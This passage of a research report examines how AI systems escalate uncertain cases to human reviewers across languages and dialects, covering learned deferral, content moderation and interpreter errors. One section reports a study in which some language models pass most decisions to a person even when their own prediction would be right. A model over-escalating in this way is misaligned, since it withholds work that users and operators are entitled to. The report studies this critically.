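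Research on background noise suggests how this happens. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, and found that 5% of its tokens in mild noise and 11% in heavy noise were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. Accents may affect confidence differently, and nobody seems to have published the same measurement by accent or dialect. *Advancing African-Accented Speech Recognition* (2023) used recognisers' uncertainty to choose which African-accented recordings to train on, and reduced word error rates by 27% with less data than usual. This hints that uncertainty still carries some information about errors in unfamiliar accents.

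A plausible mistranscription, like a fluent mistranslation, is dangerous because the text gives no sign that anything is wrong. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), some of the worst transcripts were ordinary-looking German with the wrong meaning. One changed "small" to "huge", and another changed "quarter past six" to 4.15. A booking system that received only the text would have no basis for flagging the error. To preserve signs of uncertainty, an operator has to pass on the recogniser's confidence with the text or let the reviewer hear the recording.

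Asking speakers to confirm doubtful words would catch some errors without involving staff. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes such questions but warns that people with under-represented accents may be interrupted more often and do more of the correcting. The paper does not measure either effect.

### No label, no threshold

An operator can set a separate threshold for Swahili, but usually can't tell which messages are in a particular dialect or a mix of languages. Even researchers have to guess. The tweets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* come from a collection whose creators inferred users' demographics from their locations and an analysis of their networks. A bank may not have that information, and customers might reasonably object to it guessing their race to set a threshold.

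If messages aren't labeled by dialect, the average error rate can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose a system handles 10,000 English messages without escalating them. Of these, 9,500 are in standard English, with an error rate of 4%, and 500 are in a dialect, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 4.8%, so the escalation threshold meets a target of 5%, and an audit by language would not reveal the higher error rate for the dialect.

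Automatic language identification is also least reliable for these speakers. In *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025), a spoken-language identifier correctly identified 87.6% of recordings with mainstream English accents but 55.8% of those with second-language accents. When it misidentified English spoken with a Dutch accent, it labeled it Dutch 83% of the time. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Whisper correctly identified the language of all the Midwestern American English recordings but only 61.4% of those with a Malaysian accent. A system with a different escalation threshold for each language could therefore apply the Dutch threshold to someone speaking English.

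Romanised text can cause similar confusion. In *Script Gap*, the phrase "appears regional" occurred 37 times in Claude's explanations of its wrong answers on Roman-script messages, and once in its explanations of right ones. The team picked out such phrases after the fact and did not test this one as a trigger, but it suggests that Claude often couldn't tell which language it was reading.

Auditing a group is easier than setting a threshold for it, because an audit needs a representative sample rather than a correct label for every user. *Voxlect* (2025) used a classifier to predict the dialects of Mandarin and German speakers, then compared speech recognisers' error rates by predicted dialect. The broad conclusions were the same as when speakers were grouped by their true dialects. For example, error rates were lower for standard Mandarin than for regional varieties. But the comparison left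 out recordings if the classifier's probability for the predicted dialect was 0.7 or less. This is a reasonable way to avoid mislabelled speakers, but it could exclude people who mix dialects or whose accent is hard to place. An operator can't assume that the recogniser works equally well for them.

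## Do learned deferral rules and other triggers escalate more evenly?

Learned deferral usually makes a system more accurate, but it does not reliably make escalation more even. In experiments comparing dialects, it sometimes widened the gap between speakers. A learned rule depends on both the reviewer's skill and the model's confidence, so how good an operator's reviewers are in each language affects which cases reach them. Other systems use no threshold and escalate when the model requests help or when a message mentions something dangerous.

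### How a system learns when to defer

A learned deferral system has a classifier that picks an answer, a rule that decides whether to use it, and a person whose accuracy varies from case to case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count an error the same whether the model or the person makes it:

system loss = share of cases where the model acts and is wrong + share of cases where the person decides and is wrong

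Suppose a model handles 80% of English requests with an error rate of 3%, and staff get 5% of the rest wrong. The loss is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.034. In another language, the model handles 50% of requests with an error rate of 10%. If staff again get 5% of the rest wrong, the loss is 0.075. If they get 30% wrong, it is 0.20.

The loss is lowest when the system compares two chances for each case:

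defer if P(person is right) ≥ the model's highest class probability

If reviews cost something, the developer subtracts that cost from the person's chance of being right. Using a fixed confidence threshold amounts to assuming that the person is always right and every review costs the same.

To train the rule, the developer needs examples that each contain a case, the right answer and the person's answer. The classifier gets one extra output, "defer". Each training example raises the score of the right label and, if the person was right, the score of "defer". Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible solution to this training problem follows the ideal rule. If the two possible labels have chances of 0.6 and 0.4 and the person has a 0.8 chance of being right, the trained scores are 0.33 and 0.22 for the labels and 0.44 for "defer", so the case goes to the person.

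A simpler method is to train the classifier first, then train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two. Training everything together lets the classifier focus on the cases people get wrong, and can require less data. In a test with 2,000 training images, the system was 70% accurate when trained together and 62% when trained separately. This is encouraging for languages with little data, but the task was sorting photos and the reviewer was simulated.

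### Weak reviewers see fewer cases

Suppose the model's best answer to a Swahili request has a 60% chance of being right. The deferral rule escalates the request if the reviewer is a Swahili speaker who would be right 95% of the time. It lets the model act if the only reviewer depends on a poor translation and would be right 55% of the time. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would escalate the request in both cases.

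With that reviewer, letting the model act is more accurate than escalating, but 40% of the model's answers in these cases will be wrong and nobody will review them. Learned deferral therefore leads to missed escalations where an operator has no reviewers who can read the language well. Hiring a Swahili speaker would solve the staffing problem, but the rule was trained on the old reviewers and will keep withholding cases until the operator retrains it.

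The system also has to estimate how likely the model and the reviewer each are to be right. The model's confidence is already less trustworthy in many languages. Estimating the reviewer's chance requires examples of competent speakers judging cases in that language, and these are scarce. Suppose the training data contain 20 Javanese cases and the reviewer got 16 right. The estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 58% to 92%. If the model's confidence is 70%, 20 cases are too few to determine whether the model or the reviewer is more likely to be right.

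An operator's own records may also mislead. They contain reviewers' answers only for cases the previous system escalated. If those reviewers couldn't read Javanese, the records will make people in general look bad at judging Javanese requests.

Mozannar and Sontag tested one remedy for scarce reviews, again on photos. Only 5,000 of 55,000 training images came with a person's answer, so they trained a model to predict where the person would have erred on the rest. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, against 95.1% for the separately trained rule. Part of the gain came from deferring more often, since the system handled only 52% of the images alone, compared with 79% for the separately trained rule. The simulated person, based on real annotators' answers, was at least 90% accurate on every kind of image, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on cases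 in a language that most reviewers can't read.

### A fair reviewer can still widen the gap

To compare dialects, Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Software predicted which tweets were in African American English (AAE). The researchers again simulated the reviewers, with a set accuracy in each dialect. They measured fairness by the false-alarm gap, which is the share of harmless AAE tweets that the system flagged as hateful or offensive, minus the share of other harmless tweets that it flagged.

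The table gives system accuracy and then the false-alarm gap in points. The classifier alone was right 88.3% of the time, with a gap of 23 points. The rule in the last column had access to the reviewer's true accuracy and each tweet's predicted dialect.

| Simulated reviewer | Trained separately | Trained together | Reviewer's accuracy known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate in both dialects | 93.2%; 45 | 93.4%; 29 | 93.6%; 32 |
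| 75% in AAE, 90% in other tweets | 92.4%; 41 | 92.9%; 37 | 93.2%; 45 |
| 90% in AAE, 75% in other tweets | 90.6%; 15 | 90.4%; 23 | 91.1%; 15 |

Every system was more accurate with a reviewer. But a reviewer who was equally good in both dialects widened the gap from 23 points to between 29 and 45. With that reviewer, the rule in the last column is a confidence threshold of 0.9. So one version of learned deferral was about as uneven as a fixed threshold, and the other was clearly worse.

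A reviewer can correct only the errors that reach them. If the classifier assigns high confidence to its false alarms on AAE tweets and low confidence to those on other tweets, review will mostly help the other speakers. The paper gives only the difference between the two false-alarm rates, so it cannot confirm this explanation. But the rate for other tweets can't be below zero, so a gap of 45 points means the system flagged at least 45% of harmless AAE tweets.

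The gap was smallest with a reviewer who was worse at judging non-AAE tweets. The smaller gap may have helped AAE speakers less than it seems, because more false alarms on non-AAE tweets would also narrow it.

Giving a deferral rule better information about the reviewer isn't enough to fix the problem. When the reviewer was weaker in AAE, the rule that accounted for this had the best accuracy in its row and the largest gap. It sent that reviewer fewer AAE tweets, which was reasonable given the weakness but left more of the classifier's own errors in place.

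### Real reviewers, and no answer key

In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) extended learned deferral to a pool of reviewers. For each post, their rule assigns a weight to every reviewer and to the classifier, then decides by weighted vote. Besides simulations, they ran a test with 170 crowd workers, who labelled 1,471 tweets and could see each tweet's predicted dialect. The average worker was right 77% of the time, but individuals ranged from 38% to 98%. Of the 170 workers, 75 were more accurate on tweets in African-American English and 92 were more accurate on other tweets.

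| System accuracy with real reviewers | Other tweets | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 76% | 80% |
| Learned deferral | 87% | 83% |
| Learned deferral, both dialects weighted equally in training | 87% | 81% |
| Learned deferral, trained to help the worse-off dialect | 87% | 83% |

Deferral added 3 points for AAE tweets and 11 for other tweets, turning a 4-point lead for AAE into a 4-point deficit. The paper concludes that the method improved fairness, but these figures don't show that. They are also uncertain, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points. Neither fairness adjustment made a clear difference.

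In a simulation with 20 invented reviewers, the last method in the table had cut the accuracy gap between dialects from 10 points to 1. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the real test had too few labels per person for the method to learn each person's strengths, since each worker judged only 50 to 100 tweets. The method was also impractical with real reviewers because, when it could consult only a limited number of people, it needed about 60 per tweet to match or beat the classifier alone.

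These tests also score answers against the dataset's original labels, and annotators of such datasets have tended to mistake harmless AAE for abuse. A worker who correctly judged an AAE tweet harmless could therefore be marked wrong, and the rule would learn to rely on that person less.

An operator entering a new language may have no verified labels, only its own reviewers' judgments. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) analyses this situation. Suppose three-quarters of reviewers are always right about standard English and guess on AAE, while the rest are always right about AAE and guess on standard English. A randomly chosen reviewer is right on 87.5% of standard English posts (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) and 62.5% of AAE posts. The system then treats the reviewers' combined answer as correct and gives more weight to those who agree with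 it. The paper proves that further training of this kind does not reduce the 25-point gap.

They propose starting with some outside knowledge, such as which dialect each reviewer writes. They tested this with 40 simulated reviewers, 30 of them worse at AAE. Randomly chosen committees of five were 66% accurate in the worse-served dialect and 87% accurate in the other. Telling the system about just two good reviewers for each dialect raised accuracy to 72% and 88%, which narrowed the gap but still left it at 16 points.

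The paper reports that standard English is served worse than AAE, but the labels are probably swapped. A random committee of five should be right on about 66% of AAE posts and 88% of other posts, given how the paper defines its simulated reviewers.

This remedy should carry over to languages, because asking reviewers which languages they read is easier than measuring their accuracy in each. The only evidence for it so far is a simulation in which reviewers make random mistakes. Real reviewers who don't know a dialect may all misread a phrase the same way, and then a larger committee won't help.

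None of these experiments compares languages, although Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained an escalation rule for content moderation and tested it on multilingual material. The rule combines token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and flags for missing evidence and for cases the written policy doesn't cover. It gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty.

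But this rule predicts only whether the model is right, not whether the reviewer will be, so it is closer to an improved confidence score than to full learned deferral. Its cost formula assumes that reviewers catch every escalated error, which is too optimistic for a language that no reviewer reads well.

### When the model decides for itself

A language model can also decide whether to answer or hold back. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* on three models that are now old, including GPT-4, and found that methods that worked in English did worse in languages with less data. When asked to state its confidence, the open model Aya-13B gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question in those languages, so a confidence threshold would be useless there.

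Feng and colleagues had the model answer a question, criticise its own answer in three related languages, and then judge whether the answer was true. For a Bengali question, these would be languages close to Bengali in grammar, geography or ancestry. The table shows how often GPT-4 made the right choice, answering when it was right and abstaining when it was wrong.

| GPT-4 on exam questions | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
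|---|---|---|
| Criticism in the question's own language | 72.8% | 61.3% |
| Criticism in English | 78.9% | 61.7% |
| Criticism in related languages | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Using criticism in related languages instead of English cut the gap from 17 points to 11. That is an improvement on this measure, but it counts missed and needless escalations equally, so a model that knows 35% of the answers would score 65% by abstaining every time. The questions were also machine-translated from English, so some errors may come from the translation.

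A later method, *MKA* (Duwal, 2025), looks for agreement across languages instead of criticism. It translates a question into six other languages, asks the model in each, translates the answers back, and abstains if they differ too much. By the paper's measure, the best score with the method was higher than the best score without it by 71% in Bengali, 20% in Swahili and 16% in English, but lower by 25% in Yoruba and 12% in Japanese.

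These figures may overstate how well the method works. The score with the method gives credit for abstaining on a wrong answer, while the comparison score counts only right answers. The test had only 200 questions per language, and Duwal appears to have used the same questions to choose each model's cut-off. Duwal attributes the loss in Yoruba to poor translation, which is plausible because the translation model scored far lower in Yoruba than in Swahili. If so, the method's warnings are least dependable in the languages where users most need them. Translation quality is a less obvious explanation for the loss in Japanese.

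Even a model that knows its own accuracy may not escalate when it should. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. Each prompt included a hint and stated its accuracy. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

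| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A tipping point over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would still escalate more than half of its decisions even if the hint were always right. Model size and family did not predict the tipping point. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini come from the same developer, but their tipping points are 38 percentage points apart.

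Depending on a model's tipping point, the same drop in accuracy between languages can lead to either more wrong answers or more escalation. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in English and 70% in Swahili. With a tipping point of 53%, it would act on most requests in both languages, and Swahili speakers would get three times as many wrong answers. With a tipping point of 81%, it would tend to act in English and escalate in Swahili. The operator might not have chosen either policy, and could switch from one to the other just by changing models.

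Instructions helped only some of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. This instruction alone raised the share of correct choices from 65% to 76% for GPT-5-mini, but only from 62% to 64% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the models also used extra reasoning, the shares reached 87% and 79%.

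Training Qwen3.5-9B to work out the expected cost step by step worked far better. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of decision it hadn't seen in training, as long as it was told its accuracy. Without that information, it made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. An operator using such a model in Swahili would first have to measure its accuracy in that language, and that average still wouldn't show which answers are wrong.

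### Escalating by what the message says

A system can escalate whenever a message mentions certain dangers, regardless of the model's confidence. MATRI, a maternal-health assistant on WhatsApp in India, works this way in English, Hindi and Assamese. When it detects an urgent problem, it sends expert-written advice to get care immediately or the same day, without a staff member reading the message first.

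*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with several layers of checks. The system first uses fixed patterns to detect explicit signs such as heavy bleeding. If none match, it compares an English translation of the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. If that finds no match either, a language model writes a reply, which a final check can replace with the urgent advice.

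The team tested MATRI in each language on messages based on 150 patient profiles. Each language's test included 90 messages that called for urgent care.

| Messages needing care | English | Hindi | Assamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 82 (91.1%) | 80 (88.9%) | 77 (85.6%) |
| Immediate emergencies missed | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Same-day cases missed | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Emergencies given only same-day advice | 5 | 6 | 3 |

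These gaps are much smaller than those for confidence thresholds in sorting users' requests, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. English and Assamese differ by five messages out of 90, which could be chance. The three missed emergencies in Assamese are more worrying than the overall rate suggests, because delay does the most harm in emergencies. Across all three languages, 13% of the messages that didn't need urgent care triggered the advice.

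The last check, which runs after the language model has written a reply, triggered 160 of the 263 escalations. An operator who copied only the patterns and the symptom list would therefore lose much of the protection. The symptom list also depends on translation, so it can miss a mistranslated symptom.

Results on real messages are less complete. Among 781 questions from users, 17 triggered a prepared reply. Experts agreed with 15 of those decisions but did not check the other 764 questions for missed emergencies in the same way. Real messages may also be harder than the test, since strong models recognised only about two-thirds of the emergencies in *Script Gap*.

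A system that detects danger must also give advice the user can read. MATRI's urgent replies were at first available only in English, so an Assamese speaker could get a correct warning but be unable to read it. Jha and colleagues gave this as a reason to translate the replies before deployment.

### Some of the gap is a guess about place

A model can give different advice in two languages even when it understands both equally well. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages about the same patient, a 38-year-old with two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and morning nausea. The model could recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong ran each version 30 times, then repeated the test with an added sentence saying that the patient was in the United States.

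| Emergency room recommended | No location given | Patient in the US |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms almost equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. When Wong placed the English-speaking patient in Mumbai, the emergency room rate fell from 30% to 0%, the same as for the Hindi message with no location. Placing the patient in Tokyo lowered it to 7%. Translating the Japanese message into English raised the rate from 0% to 37%, so the Japanese message did convey the symptoms.

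Wong concludes that the model uses language to guess the patient's country and then follows that country's medical customs. The results support this, but the guess can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, naming the US should have made the rates equal. Instead, the gap reversed, with Hindi speakers getting emergency advice far more often than English speakers. Wong doesn't explain why.

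The study is also small, with one model and one set of symptoms. It repeated the same message 30 times, which shows how much the model's answers vary but can't show whether different wording would change them. No clinicians said what the right advice was, so the 0% in Hindi might be a missed escalation in San Francisco but reasonable advice in Mumbai.

Still, the finding suggests an easy precaution: operators can tell the model where users are, or have it ask if they don't know. The choice of trigger also matters. In this test, a system that called a nurse whenever the model recommended the emergency room would never have called one for the Hindi message without a location. A system that called a nurse whenever the severity score reached 7 would probably have treated all six languages much the same.

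## Can the human reviewer understand what is escalated?

Escalation helps only if the case reaches someone who can judge it. In content moderation, where the public record is fullest, reviewers often have to judge posts in dialects they don't speak or languages they can't read. Review can fail because no reviewer knows the language, because the reviewer sees only a machine translation, or because the queue is so long that the decision comes too late. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and from company data that outsiders can't check, so it is better at showing how these failures happen than how common they are.

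### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. The Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta, recommended an independent review, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility.

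For *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), BSR studied internal data and individual cases, and interviewed Meta's staff and people affected. In both Arabic and Hebrew, Meta removed some content wrongly and failed to remove some that broke its rules. It wrongly removed more content in Arabic, relative to the number of speakers, and more often missed violations in Hebrew.

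Part of the reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, which partly follow US law, also contributed. Without a classifier, a Hebrew post gets no score that could send it to a reviewer, so it stays up unreviewed unless a user reports it. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

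Arabic posts were flagged, but their reviewers may not have understood them. BSR asked Meta to investigate two possible causes of the wrongful removals. The classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Hebrew had less of this problem because it is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so a Hebrew-speaking reviewer probably also knows the context.

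The two causes can reinforce each other, because reviewers' decisions become training data for the classifier. If reviewers misread badly routed posts, the classifier may learn to score harmless posts in the dialect too high, as with African American English. The software may then remove those posts automatically instead of escalating them.

A reviewer's lack of context can also do damage directly. BSR reports that a worker at an outsourcing company took terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

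BSR published no error rates because Meta's data were not reliable enough to disclose. It was also unknown how much content in each language broke the rules. If a larger share of Arabic posts was borderline, some of the difference in wrongful removals would have appeared even with equally good reviewers.

### Routing by dialect took more than three years

In its reply, Meta (2022) said it had launched a Hebrew classifier, was testing ways to send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect, and had begun experimenting with software to identify a post's dialect. Hiring was harder to speed up, since recruiting and training people with the right language skills can take longer than an emergency allows.

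According to the Middle East Institute, Meta acknowledged internally soon after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 that it had not been using its new Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data.

Meta (2024) reports that during the war that followed, it added moderation staff or other resources for Hebrew and routed Arabic posts more precisely. Its full dialect-routing system started only in November 2024, two years after BSR recommended better routing and three and a half years after the crisis. The system detects a post's dialect and prioritizes sending it to the moderators most likely to understand it.

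Meta (2025) expects routing posts by dialect to reduce errors but gives no measurements. The expectation is reasonable, but the benefit depends on identifying the dialect correctly, which is hardest when people mix dialects or write Arabic in Latin letters. And if the company has hired few people from a region, even the moderator "most likely to understand" a post from there may not understand it well.

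### Who reviews posts in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua?

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results of an 18-month study of moderation in these four languages by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit. The team interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and digital rights advocates, surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, and held discussions with 39 experts in language technology.

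| Language | What happens at the review step | Users surveyed who reported a removal or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Moderators also get posts from other Arab regions, so a Tunisian may judge a post from the Gulf | 41% |
| Swahili | Kenyans do most of the reviewing, with few Tanzanians | 22% |
| Tamil | Some moderators see only an English machine translation | 58% |
| Quechua | A few moderators cover varieties that differ widely, and one company sometimes translates posts into Spanish | 42% |

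Hiring practices explain some of these mismatches. Platforms outsource much of the work to companies that prefer to hire locally to avoid arranging visas. That is why so few Tanzanians review Swahili posts, although Tanzania has more Swahili speakers than any other country. New moderators get about two weeks of training, then take a dialect test that interviewees described as easy.

*Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) found that large US platforms often assign posts to reviewers at random, even when they employ Tamil speakers. An employee at one platform said this keeps decisions consistent around the world. Random assignment may well prevent regional teams from developing their own versions of the rules, but it can also send a Tamil post to someone in Europe while a Tamil speaker reviews something else.

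The survey figures in the table are not error rates, because partner organisations recruited the respondents, who may not be typical users, and some of the removals they reported were probably justified. The survey also had no English-speaking group for comparison. The low figure for Swahili is still a reason not to assume that poorly matched reviewers always remove too much, since they can also miss content that should be removed. Some Quechua speakers told the researchers that they post in Quechua rather than Spanish because moderators often leave Quechua posts alone.

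Even a fluent reviewer may have no suitable rule to apply. Quechua moderators worked with policies that had been translated from English to Spanish and then to Quechua. They described leaving harmful posts up because the offensive terms had no Spanish equivalent, so the posts didn't clearly violate any policy.

The Tanzanian platform JamiiForums shows that better matching is possible. It relies mainly on human moderators, who judge posts by the language and context of each country. Elswah and colleagues report that users are largely satisfied, but the platform has only about three million users, and nobody knows whether the approach would work for a company the size of Meta.

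These gaps are hard to measure from public reports. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report their moderation staff and the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Arabic, Hebrew, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua are not official EU languages, so a platform can meet this requirement without giving either figure for them. Even for French or Polish, a headcount doesn't show how many cases each person handles or which dialects they know. And if a platform counts an automated removal as wrong only after a successful appeal, its error rate leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed.

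### A reviewer who reads a translation inherits its errors

Machine translation lets a company claim that a person checks posts in every language, but the reviewer can judge only what the translation conveys. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a leaked Facebook document about human moderators using automated translation. In the Tamil study, some reviewers weren't told which language a post had been translated from. If a sentence seemed odd, they didn't know which mistranslations to expect or which colleague to ask.

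The damage is greatest when the software has judged the same translation that the reviewer reads. As a hypothetical example, suppose the software escalates 100 posts that it has judged wrongly. The translation changed the meaning of 60 of them, while the other 40 were translated correctly and the software made some other mistake.

| | Errors from translation (60) | Other errors (40) | Total corrected |
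|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who reads the original and corrects 90% | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Reviewer who reads the translation and corrects 10% of translation errors and 90% of others | 6 | 36 | 42 |

Even if the second reviewer is as careful as the first, 58 errors remain. The operator's records will show that a person looked at those 58 cases and agreed with the software, so the escalations will look unnecessary. If the operator responds by lowering the confidence threshold, fewer cases will go to people, even though the software was wrong in all 58.

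Some bad decisions in languages such as Tamil are hard to blame on translation. A journalist told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms found no violation in death threats written in Tamil, yet removed a screenshot the journalist had posted of abusive messages. Even a poor translation should usually convey "I'm going to kill you", so perhaps no person read the report, or someone read it too quickly. Users can't tell which happened. Of the 110 Tamil survey respondents who had reported a post, 69 were dissatisfied with the response.

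The meaning of caste-based slurs is more likely to get lost. The same journalist said that platforms sometimes remove misogynist slurs in Tamil but never caste-based ones. A literal translation may not show that a word demeans a particular caste, and a reviewer from elsewhere may not know that it does. Translation is only part of the problem, because US companies' policies often didn't mention caste, and advocates say platforms ignored the lists of slurs they had sent.

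### How a longer queue multiplies the wait

Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 cases a day. In an eight-hour shift with a one-hour break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds per case. These quotas may be higher than average. The same report cites more than 15,000 outsourced Facebook moderators and about 3 million posts a day, or roughly 200 posts per moderator, though not all moderators work every day.

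The time needed to clear a day's escalated posts is

days to clear = posts received × share escalated ÷ (reviewers × posts each can review per day)

Suppose a platform gets the same number of posts in English and in another language, B. It escalates 20% of the English posts and 50% of the B posts, and has four reviewers who read English for every one who reads B.

| | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
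| Posts received in a day | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Posts escalated | 1,400 | 3,500 |
| Reviewers | 4 | 1 |
| Posts they can review in a day | 2,800 | 700 |
| Time to clear the queue | Half a day | 5 days |

The escalation rate in B is 2.5 times as high and the team is a quarter of the size, so the queue takes 2.5 × 4 = 10 times as long to clear. If the B reviewer worked at the upper quota of 1,000 posts a day, the queue would take three and a half days to clear instead of five, but the reviewer would have 25 seconds for each post instead of 36.

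If 3,500 posts arrive in B every day and the reviewer handles 700, the backlog grows by 2,800 a day and reaches 28,000 after ten days. Someone whose post joins the queue then will wait about 40 days for a decision, even if the decision is right.

Long waits can appear even when a team has enough capacity on average, because posts don't arrive at regular intervals. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrival and review times,

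average time to a decision = 1 ÷ (posts the reviewer can handle per day − posts escalated per day)

If a team can review 700 posts a day and receives 630 escalations, the average wait is 1/70 of a working day, or about 7 minutes. With 693 escalations, it is 1/7 of a day, or about 69 minutes. A 10% increase in escalations makes the wait ten times as long. A small language team that looks busy but adequate can therefore fall behind when the model's confidence drops slightly, for example after an update.

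Crises put far more strain on a team. BSR reports that on peak days in May 2021, cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number, and that Meta didn't have enough reviewers who spoke Arabic or Hebrew. A team that normally uses half its capacity would need five days at full capacity to review the cases from one such day.

The harm from a delay depends on what the platform does with the post in the meantime. If the post stays up, a threat remains visible to the person it targets. If the platform hides the post, an eyewitness report may reappear only after people have stopped looking for news of the event. Wrongful removals in May 2021 also had lasting effects, because each one could add a strike to the user's account. Strikes could reduce how many people saw the user's later posts, and they stayed in place unless the user appealed.

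### When reviewers run short, the software may act alone

An operator with too few reviewers can hire more, accept longer waits or let the software decide more cases. After the attack of 7 October 2023, Meta relied more on its software. The software's score here estimates the chance that content breaks the rules, so lowering the threshold makes the software act on more posts.

Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Meta cut the threshold for offensive content in the region from 80% to 40%, and then to 25% for Palestinian areas. A Meta spokesperson said that more comments from Palestinians were breaking the rules. If a score of 25% meant a 25% chance that a comment broke the rules, three out of four comments with that score would have been harmless. If the classifiers were also less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, as BSR suspected,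 Meta lowered the threshold most in the areas where the scores were less reliable.

According to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*, the board accepted that lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts when few reviewers were available. But it also found that they led to more wrongful removals.

One of these was an Instagram video from November 2023 that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, with injured or dead people, including children, on the ground. According to Quartz, software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score. An appeal is normally how a user gets a case to a person, but no person saw this one.

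Meta withheld strikes for some automatic removals during this period, which spared users one of the lasting penalties seen in 2021. It had described the lower thresholds as temporary, but the Oversight Board noted that they were still in force on 11 December, two months after the attack.

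## What do interpreter errors show about the harm of failing to call for help?

Interpreter errors show that a misunderstanding can do serious harm when neither side notices it, because then nobody has a reason to call for help. Hospitals have relied on a kind of escalation for decades, in which a doctor who shares little language with a patient judges whether the conversation is going well enough or needs an interpreter. The doctor's sense of having understood is like a model's confidence. A doctor who carries on with a mistaken understanding has missed an escalation, while one who calls an interpreter unnecessarily has made a needless one.

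Unlike the benchmark studies, the medical evidence on interpreter errors shows what happened to people afterwards. It can't provide error rates for AI systems, and much of it comes from small studies or single cases.

### Conversations that seemed to work

*Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States* (Flores, 2006) describes a 12-year-old boy, Raul, who came to a Boston emergency department with dizziness and a headache. His mother spoke no English, the doctor spoke little Spanish and no interpreter was available, so Raul interpreted for himself. His mother said he had been very dizzy ("mareado"). The doctor asked whether she meant that he looked yellow ("amarillo" in Spanish). Raul asked his mother, who said he had seemed dizzy and pale ("pálido"), but he told the doctor that he had been "like paralyzed".

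The doctor was right to check, but did so through the same unreliable interpreter and got another wrong symptom in place of the first.

The best-known case is Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old in Florida. Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016) summarises research on the case by Gail Price-Wise, who runs a centre for cultural competency and spoke to his mother. On 22 January 1980, Ramirez developed a severe headache, and an ambulance took him to hospital in a coma. His mother and his girlfriend's mother blamed a hamburger he had eaten at lunch and thought he was "intoxicado", which in Cuban Spanish means ill from something one ate or drank. The doctors concluded that he had probably taken a drug overdose on purpose, but he was bleeding inside the skull. Two days passed before a doctor noticed signs of a neurological disorder, and by then the damage had left him quadriplegic. The case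 ended in a $71 million settlement.

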